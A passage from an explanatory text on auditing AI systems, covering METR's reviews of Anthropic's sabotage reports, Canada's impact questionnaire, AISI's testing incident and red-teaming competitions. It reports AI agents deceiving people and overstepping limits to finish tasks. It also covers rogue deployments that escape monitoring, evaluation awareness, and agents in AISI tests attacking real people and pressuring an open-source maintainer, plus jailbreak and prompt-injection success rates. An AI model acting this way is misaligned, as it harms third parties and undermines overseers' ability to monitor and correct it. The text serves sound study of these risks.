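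The original model had looked better than it was because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model was partly predicting what the doctor already thought. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect of timing in about 77,000 Michigan hospital stays. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

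A developer could truthfully use any of these three figures in a sales document. The third is closest to what a hospital needs to know, because a warning is most valuable before the staff suspect anything.

The model could still have been useful. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of an Epic sepsis warning with 598 patients in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital. When doctors and pharmacists could see the warning, the median patient received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours when they couldn't. Patients in the first group also spent more days alive and out of hospital. The claim that patients do better when staff see the warning is different from the claim that the model predicts sepsis accurately, and it probably matters more to a hospital.

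### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

A developer that says its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe has to rely on an argument, because there are no catastrophes to count in the way that a hospital can count missed cases of sepsis. The auditor has to check whether the argument supports the claim.

In October 2025, Anthropic published an argument of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), partly as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. The report claimed that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or running copies of itself outside the company's control.

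Three broader sub-claims supported the conclusion for Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report: that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low. METR had read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and samples of its test data. It fully accepted the first of the report's three sub-claims and mostly accepted the other two. It doubted that Anthropic would notice simple deception that a model could carry out without writing down any reasoning about it. But it considered such deception unlikely in Opus 4 and thought a model with such limited abilities couldn't do much harm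 anyway.

METR also questioned whether some of the evidence supported the claims. For example, Anthropic had trained models with planted flaws to test whether its auditors could find them, and they did. METR thought those flaws were too broad and too easy to trigger to show that the auditors would find a subtle or rare one.

METR's most useful contribution was probably to ask for details. Anthropic monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training rewards or punishes that text, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it is going to do. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for more information, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company hadn't checked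 one of its own assumptions carefully enough, though nobody had necessarily lied.

METR couldn't verify everything Anthropic told it. Anthropic provided estimates of "effective compute", a measure of how much more training Opus 4 had received than earlier models after allowing for better methods, but METR had no direct way to confirm them. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's written answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but it had interviewed only one by the time of publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, though one volunteer's account is a very limited check on a large company's claims.

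### Right answer, weak evidence

METR's doubts grew in 2026, though its overall conclusions changed much less. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it was uncertain about the sub-claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals its developer didn't intend) from Anthropic's tests.

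One reason was evaluation awareness, where a model detects that it is being tested and may behave differently. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth how much evaluation awareness affected them. Another reason was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, mainly a small survey of its own employees.

Anthropic's private answers settled some of METR's concerns. The company had automatically scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. A basic human check found no sign that those tasks were worse than the others, and METR became less worried. Other answers revealed new problems, including methodological flaws in a test of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks. The model had probably scored lower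 than Anthropic reported, which was reassuring, but METR now thought it somewhat more likely that other experiments in the report also contained errors.

Anthropic used the same survey in its separate argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and the argument left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

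METR acknowledged that it was more confident in its conclusion about sabotage because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is real evidence, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, two of which have sub-claims. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter) related to chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so an auditor who read only what the company believed about its safeguards would have missed it too.

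In October, METR responded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from the models in use in July was indeed low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their own review as "relatively lightweight". They had read only the company's internal version of the report, so they were judging Anthropic's argument while taking most of its evidence as given.

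These two conclusions are compatible because a model can deliberately cause a catastrophe only if it has harmful aims, is capable of carrying them out, and gets past the safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on their judgment that the models were not capable enough, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an auditor can't rule out a 20% chance that a model has harmful aims, or a 50% chance that it would get past the safeguards if it tried to act on them. But the auditor is confident that there is at most a one in 1,000 chance that a model with such aims is capable of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance is then at most

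0.20 × 0.50 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

If the chance that the next model is capable enough is one in ten, the same calculation gives

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in 100

The evidence about aims and safeguards is no worse than before, but the risk is a hundred times higher. An argument that depends on models' limited abilities gets weaker as models improve, and developers are trying hard to improve them.

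Making a best guess is also different from ruling something out. The auditor of the hospital's chatbot estimated an error rate below the limit but couldn't rule out one above it. METR was in a similar position, but it had no sample from which to calculate a margin of error.

More worryingly, Jurkovic and colleagues also said they weren't confident their methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If METR would probably have reached the same conclusion about a more dangerous model, its agreement is only weak evidence that this one is safe. Readers who see only "METR agrees that the risk is low" will miss this.

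### What Anthropic could remove

A developer can keep information from readers by removing passages from its own report and sometimes from the auditor's review.

METR has judged the first kind of redaction by its extent, the reasons given for it, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions in the 2025 pilot report justified on balance. At METR's request, Anthropic also summarised some of the hidden information about how its models differed. METR found five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property. One of those four contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive.

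A developer can also leave evidence out without marking a redaction. The automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the employee survey, which readers couldn't see. It contained no specific redactions for METR to judge, and METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

Anthropic's rights over METR's own text have varied:

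| METR's review | What Anthropic could do | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | Block publication or remove any part | Anthropic removed nothing; METR made minor changes after its comments |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Remove any non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
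| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Remove any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The reviewers agreed to the October 2026 terms before Anthropic announced the employee-like access that rules out a veto. To its credit, Anthropic didn't use its veto over that review, which criticised the company quite strongly. But a right to block publication can influence what reviewers write even if the company never uses it. Jurkovic and colleagues addressed this worry by stating that they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Readers have to trust them on this, but the statement is still useful, and every review with such terms should include one.

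### Twice as fast

METR based its assessment of research acceleration, published on 5 November 2026, on its own questions rather than on an Anthropic document. It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The questions need separate answers because a company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more computers.

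METR's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR as saying that the company appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. METR was confident that growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, but it only guessed that AI itself was responsible for much of it.

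The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower. METR also warned that if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, the recent acceleration would look larger than it was. Members of METR's team disagreed about some of this.

Readers can't do much to resolve the disagreement. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. An outside expert might interpret the evidence differently, but would need to see it first. By contrast, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, redacted information mattered to the conclusions only where METR explicitly says so.

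The assessment still has some value, because METR chose the question, could publish its answer, and told readers which kinds of evidence were missing. An outsider can reasonably treat the doubling as an informed judgement by people who saw the data. But a second team couldn't check it by repeating a measurement, the way other hospitals can with the Epic study.

METR didn't work with the newest models directly either. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR received test scores and training data for unreleased models, but neither asked for nor got the chance to try them. METR inspected records and interviewed the people who produced them, but did not re-measure the scores.

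### When a true claim doesn't help

The assessment also showed how a developer can mislead readers with a statement that may well be true. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

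A factor of 1.97 is less than two, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined something like 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An auditor who marked the sentence "true" would have missed the problem. Overall, METR thought the public report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when it needs to take more precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report, according to its list of policy changes. When a developer claims to be below a threshold that has changed, the auditor should report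 both the old and new thresholds and say whether the company would have passed under each.

A claim can also be true but irrelevant to the person relying on it. The 2025 pilot report covered only sabotage by the model itself and deliberately excluded other dangers, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon. METR's agreement with the report therefore did not establish that Claude was safe. The vendor of the CV-ranking tool could prove that the tool's top-ranked applicants stay longer even if it rejects nearly every woman who applies.

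Developers choose which claims to make and have good reason to choose ones that will pass an audit. A developer that publishes a detailed argument also gives critics more to object to than a rival that publishes nothing. METR's long list of objections therefore does not show that Anthropic is less careful than companies that have never published such an argument.

The auditor can correct for this by writing some of the claims. In the pilot review, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions that its own conclusions would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Anthropic had to say, for example, whether anyone had ever seen the model deliberately do badly in tests during training, and whether what METR had received left out anything essential about the model's dangerous abilities. METR published the list but couldn't publish the answers.

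A buyer of the CV-ranking tool can do something similar with less secrecy. It can write down what it needs to be true, such as "version 3 shortlists women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, among applicants like ours", and ask the vendor to put it in the contract. If the vendor refuses, the buyer knows before paying for an audit that the vendor won't guarantee the claim.

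## Assessing risk before release or wider use

A guarantee in the contract helps the buyer of the CV-ranking tool only after something has gone wrong. Before the tool ranks anyone, the buyer also needs to know what could go wrong, how often, and whether that is acceptable. The auditor has to forecast these problems because nobody has been harmed yet.

A risk assessor has to predict how a system and the people around it will behave in places where nobody has used it. This is the main difference from testing compliance, where the auditor can usually compare a rule with a record of what somebody did.

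The criterion in these assessments is a limit on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. The organisation that wants to release the system often sets this limit itself. Readers should check whether it set the limit before or after seeing the test results.

### From a description to a release decision

Suppose a retailer has tried the tool in one city and now wants to use it for all its hiring, about 50,000 applications a year. The assessor first describes which version the retailer will use, who applies, and what recruiters do with the ranking. A bad ranking does more damage if recruiters read only the top 20 CVs than if they read them all.

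The assessor then lists who the tool could harm and how. The list might include women whom the tool ranks too low, people with career gaps because of illness, and people whose CVs the software can't read properly. Recruiters and job seekers should help write it, because developers tend to think of the failures they already test for. Nobody will test for or guard against a harm missing from the list, so omitting a harm can matter more than estimating a listed one poorly.

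The assessor then estimates likelihood and severity. To find out how often the software misreads a CV, the assessor runs 1,000 real ones through it and finds 20 errors. At that rate, it would misread about 1,000 of the 50,000 CVs it processes each year. If recruiters would otherwise have interviewed a fifth of those applicants, about 200 people a year would lose an interview. Most of them would miss only one, but someone who applies to several employers that use the same software could miss an interview at each of them.

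The assessor should report likelihood and severity separately. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000 people and a one-in-1,000 chance of killing one person both come to 0.001 expected deaths, but few people would treat them alike.

Some harms can happen only if the system has a particular ability, so the assessor tests for it. For example, if a hiring tool can't work out an applicant's sex from a CV without a name, that rules out one way it could discriminate. Assessors rely much more on these tests for frontier models, because there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate the risk.

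Safeguards should count only as far as someone has tested them. The retailer says that its recruiters will look over every low-ranked CV and catch the misread ones. The assessor slips 100 misread CVs into the recruiters' normal work, and they catch 60. The residual risk is then

200 × (1 − 0.60) = 80 people a year

An assessor who accepted the retailer's claim would have estimated zero. The test used only 100 planted CVs, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%. That gives an estimate of about 60 to 100 people, and uncertainty about the misreading rate widens the range further. If the recruiters knew about the test, they may also have read more carefully than usual.

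Eighty people a year is hard to judge without knowing how many are harmed now. If recruiters working without the tool already overlook 150 qualified applicants a year, the tool might reduce the total. But it would probably harm different people, and the assessor should say who they are.

Finally, the assessor sets conditions for release. The retailer might start with 5,000 applications, keep the recruiters' check, inspect 300 CVs a month, and suspend the rankings if the software misreads more than 5% of the inspected CVs. Someone must be responsible for suspending the rankings. A condition such as "release with appropriate monitoring" is useless because nobody could show that the retailer had broken it.

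### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian government departments must complete a standard risk assessment before they automate an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, then publishes the final results.

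The risk questions cover six areas. They include why the department wants to automate, whether the algorithm can explain its outputs, how long the effects of a decision last and whether anyone can reverse them. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and whether people can challenge a decision. Here are the current maximum scores, with invented answers for a system that helps officials decide benefit claims:

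| Area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | 65 | 169 | 92 |
| **Mitigation score** | 41 | 77 | 62 |

If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department takes 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The benefits system has 62 of 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, so it qualifies:

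92 × 0.85 = 78.2, and 78.2 / 169 ≈ 46%

A score of up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above 75% is Level IV (very high). The benefits system is therefore at Level II. The level determines what the department must do next, including the type of peer review it needs and how far humans must be involved in decisions.

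Small changes to the answers can move the system to a different level:

| Change to the answers | Raw score | Mitigation | Final score | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92 | 62 (80.5%) | 46% | II |
| One mitigation point fewer | 92 | 61 (79.2%) | 54% | III |
| One mitigation point fewer, and eight risk points that the team doesn't know about | 84 | 61 (79.2%) | 50% | II |

The third case arises because a team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit. But for risk questions, it means that a department that knows less about its system gets a lower risk score.

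The department also answers all the questions itself. The instructions recommend a team with several kinds of expertise but don't require its members to be independent of the project. The team has to provide documentary evidence only if asked. Many mitigation points can be earned by having a process, such as a completed privacy assessment. An assessor who followed the rule about testing safeguards would give no credit for a process until someone had shown that it worked.

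Another problem is that adding up the points lets good data practices offset severe consequences. A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 of 169 points, or 36%. That would place it at Level II, "moderate impact", despite the worst possible answers about its effects on people. A real system that harmful would surely score points elsewhere too.

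Real assessment results can be hard to interpret later. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that helps staff prioritise claims show a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a final score of 30, with no deduction for mitigation. The system was rated Level I, which required no peer review. The department probably used an earlier version of the questionnaire. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the government has changed both the questions and the scoring over time, so comparing scores from different years requires checking which version produced them.

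The questionnaire is still useful for deciding which projects deserve a closer look. It requires few resources, teams have to think about appeals and reversibility before building anything, and outsiders can dispute the published answers. But it is weak evidence that a system is safe. Someone auditing a completed assessment could start by finding the answers that would change the level and asking for the documents behind them. They could also recalculate the score with every unknown risk set to its maximum.

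### METR's assessment of four AI companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 after a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was an attempt to assess directly whether AI agents might escape the control of the company that built them. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without anyone's approval or knowledge.

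The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could publish, but they had no right to approve the public report.

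METR assessed companies instead of individual products, and intends to repeat the assessments periodically. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argues that this is a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than the usual practice of evaluating one model when it goes on sale. That seems right, because a company can use a model to develop its own software long before customers see it, and an assessment tied to the public launch would come too late to catch risks from that use.

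METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. For means, it found that agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR relied mostly on real incidents, including some that companies had reported privately, and gave little weight to benchmarks meant to measure a model's inclination to misbehave.

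On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic found weaknesses in its monitoring. However, the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so monitors that read this reasoning were likely to work.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

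This is a useful way to state a conclusion about risk, because it gives an upper and a lower bound and applies to a stated period. It also went out of date quickly. By December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was reporting in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Anyone still relying on METR's favourable finding about written reasoning would have needed to check it again.

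METR discloses other limits of the pilot. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information, so a reader can't rule out that a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says it depends on good working relationships with them.

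None of this gives much reason to doubt the main conclusion. But readers can't tell from the public report which of the four companies has the worst monitoring, so that company has less reason to improve.

### Why tests before release miss things

The retailer's tool might have to handle 30 kinds of job, 12 languages and five common CV formats, which makes 1,800 combinations. A test with 1,000 CVs can't cover them all. These CVs also came from one city, where some of the combinations may never occur. A general-purpose chatbot has far more possible uses, and its users will invent others after release.

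Assessors can also underestimate a system's abilities by giving it poor instructions or too few tools, or by stopping too soon. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 3% of attempts. An assessor who tries ten times has about a 74% chance of seeing no success. A criminal who tries 100 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures therefore don't show that the model can't do the task, so the assessor should report how many attempts the model made and with what tools.

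Even a thorough test can quickly become outdated. AISI measures hacking ability with simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. About a month after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version of the model. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts at a range that no model had solved before, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It would not have been safe to decide whether to release the newer version based on the original's results.

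A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

That figure doesn't show how often the model behaved differently as a result. A model could suspect a test every time and still act as it would otherwise, in which case the test results would still be good evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this distinction in a critique of Anthropic's documentation for the same model. Anthropic's audit used tools that examine the model's internal activity. It linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate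 of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested, which is the usual worry, but it may also behave worse if it decides that nothing in the test is real. An assessor who knows only that the model suspected a test therefore can't tell whether the result understates or overstates the risk. Running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test would help, but only if the model believes the second version is real.

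### When a test reaches real people

AISI was running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models when, on 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, AISI had stopped every run. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, describes ten runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet.

Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model's actions affected real people and organisations. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence that the agents' actions caused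 real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

Nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks third parties. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond its intended scope. The runs weren't independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

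AISI had left internet access open because a real attacker would have it, and a test without it might have underestimated the models. The agents could therefore reach real people without breaking out of a sealed environment. AISI says it had judged the risk of allowing this access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

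AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests and committed to tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and a review of how it designs tests. By 1 October it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An assessor planning such a test should follow the same steps for the test as for the product, starting by asking who could be harmed if the system does something unintended.

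The incident also affects how evaluators should interpret a model's belief that a situation isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers got similar results with other companies' models. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think the test is simulated. This is sensible, because in July the model was wrong about which people were real.

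### Is a rough forecast worth having?

Despite these problems, assessment before release can still be useful. Somebody will decide whether to release the system with or without an assessment, and even a poor forecast can improve that decision.

Suppose ten of every 100 new hiring tools are harmful, and an assessment detects 60% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 10% of the others. The assessment reduces the number of harmful tools that buyers adopt from ten to four, but it also delays nine good ones. Leaving aside its cost, it is worth having if adopting a harmful tool is more than one and a half times as bad as delaying a good one, which is a fairly low threshold for a test that misses four in ten harmful tools.

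A pass is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Of the 85 tools that pass, four are harmful, so the risk has fallen from 10% to about 5%. If the buyer then drops a human check that would have prevented 60% of the harm, the benefit is lost, because four harmful tools without the check do as much damage as ten with it. The nine good tools have then been delayed without any reduction in harm.

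Some evidence from practice suggests that testing helps. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that the institute (AISI) and developers use its findings to strengthen safeguards. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried.

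This is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the assessments. Developers had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, and the government is describing the work of its own institute. A safeguard that takes longer to break also doesn't necessarily mean less harm to users. Better evidence would be a record of releases that a developer delayed, restricted or changed because of an assessment, including what the assessor found in each case.

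Risk forecasts are hard to check. If an assessor puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 and none occurs, that outcome would have been almost as likely had the true chance been one in 50. If a developer withholds a system because the forecast risk is high, nobody learns what the system would have done.

Assessors can partly get around this by also predicting common events, so that they can soon check whether they understood the system. The retailer's assessor expects the tool to misread about 100 CVs in the first 5,000 applications and about eight qualified people to lose an interview as a result. If a review finds 300 misread CVs, the retailer should find out why before it runs the other 45,000 applications through the tool.

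## Looking for exploitable weaknesses

The retailer's forecast of 100 misread CVs in the first 5,000 assumes that nobody is trying to fool the software, but some applicants will try. If one of them discovers that a line of hidden text moves any CV to the top of the ranking and posts the trick online, the forecast is no longer much use. An auditor looking for weaknesses therefore asks whether someone can make the system fail, and is less interested in how often it fails by accident. One reproducible failure is enough to show that someone can, but a search that finds none is only weak evidence that the system is secure.

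### Why a low failure rate is little comfort

Suppose each attempt to get past a chatbot's safeguards has a 0.1% chance of success, independent of the other attempts. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A chatbot that fails on 0.1% of attempts has about a 74% chance of passing an audit of 299 random tests, yet someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of making it fail at least once.

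The 63% figure is an illustration of how small chances add up rather than a prediction, because real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and once an attack works they can usually repeat it with far better odds than one in 1,000. But 1,000 variations on a bad idea may be no more likely to work than one, and the developer might suspend the account after the first 50.

A larger random sample wouldn't solve the problem, because a statistical bound holds only if future inputs come from the same population as the tests. Suppose five of last year's 50,000 applicants used the hidden-text trick, but it spreads and 5,000 of this year's 50,000 use it. The failure rate rises from 0.01% to 10% even though nobody has changed the tool. The auditor's bound, though correct for last year's applicants, no longer applies.

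### How to run the search

The auditor begins by describing the attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, likewise starts from a threat model, which sets out the attacks a system might face. For the CV-ranking tool, the attacker might be an applicant who can submit CVs but never sees the scores. If the attacker is instead an employee of the vendor who can alter the model, the auditor needs to do a separate search for weaknesses.

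The auditor and the client also define what counts as a breach before testing starts, for example "an unqualified applicant reaches the top 20 of 500". They then agree on access and effort, such as two testers working 80 hours each. It often makes sense to give testers more access than an attacker would have, because they have only two weeks to find weaknesses that attackers can spend years looking for.

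Testers log everything they try, including what fails. If they find nothing, the log is the main evidence that they searched properly. If they find something, a second person tries to reproduce it, preferably many times, because many AI systems can respond differently to the same input. An attack that works in 14 of 20 repetitions is a weakness, but one that never works again may have succeeded by chance.

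The testers grade each weakness by the harm it could do, the skill needed to exploit it and how easily other people could copy the method. A trick that any applicant can paste into a CV in a minute is worse than one that takes a specialist 40 hours per CV, even if both lead to an interview.

The testers report the details privately to the vendor, who fixes the problem, and then they try the attack again. If it fails 20 times out of 20, the fix has almost certainly stopped that attack. But the vendor may have blocked only the exact version in the report, so the testers should also try variants. They should run some ordinary CVs through the tool as well, in case the fix penalises honest applicants.

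### Experts, programs, crowds and bounties

| Method | Cost | What it covers well | What it leaves unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert red teaming | High for each tester, often over weeks or months | A few difficult attacks in depth | Whether other experts would have found more |
| Automated search | Set-up and computing time, then very little per attempt | Huge numbers of variations on known ideas | Failures that the grading program doesn't recognise |
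| Open competition | Prizes, hosting and judging | Ideas from many people, tried on many systems | Attacks that take longer than the competition lasts, and harms that nobody chose to pursue |
| Paid bounty | A reward for each success, plus staff to check claims | The particular breach that the sponsor describes | How many skilled people tried, and anything outside the rules |

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises run by developers and a hacker conference. Crowdsourced testers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task and concentrated on harms that were easy to produce, so they may not have tried harder attacks. Experts had more time and explored their chosen risks in more detail. Organisers often disclosed what they paid the crowd but not what the experts cost, so it is hard to tell which method is better value.

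An auditor with enough money would probably combine experts, competitions and automated testing. People are better at coming up with new attacks, and a program can then try thousands of variations of each one whenever the developer changes the system.

### Two competitions to break AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition to attack AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated workplaces. Every model failed repeatedly, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, an average of about $2.80 in prize money per success.

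The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. These attacks produced violations for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours with one attempt per behaviour, depending on the model, and for nearly all of them with 10 to 100 attempts. These rates are high partly because the organisers kept only attacks that had already worked, but a criminal would also choose attacks that had worked before.

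A second competition covered indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models across 41 scenarios. The prize pool was $40,000. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action without giving its user any sign of it. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

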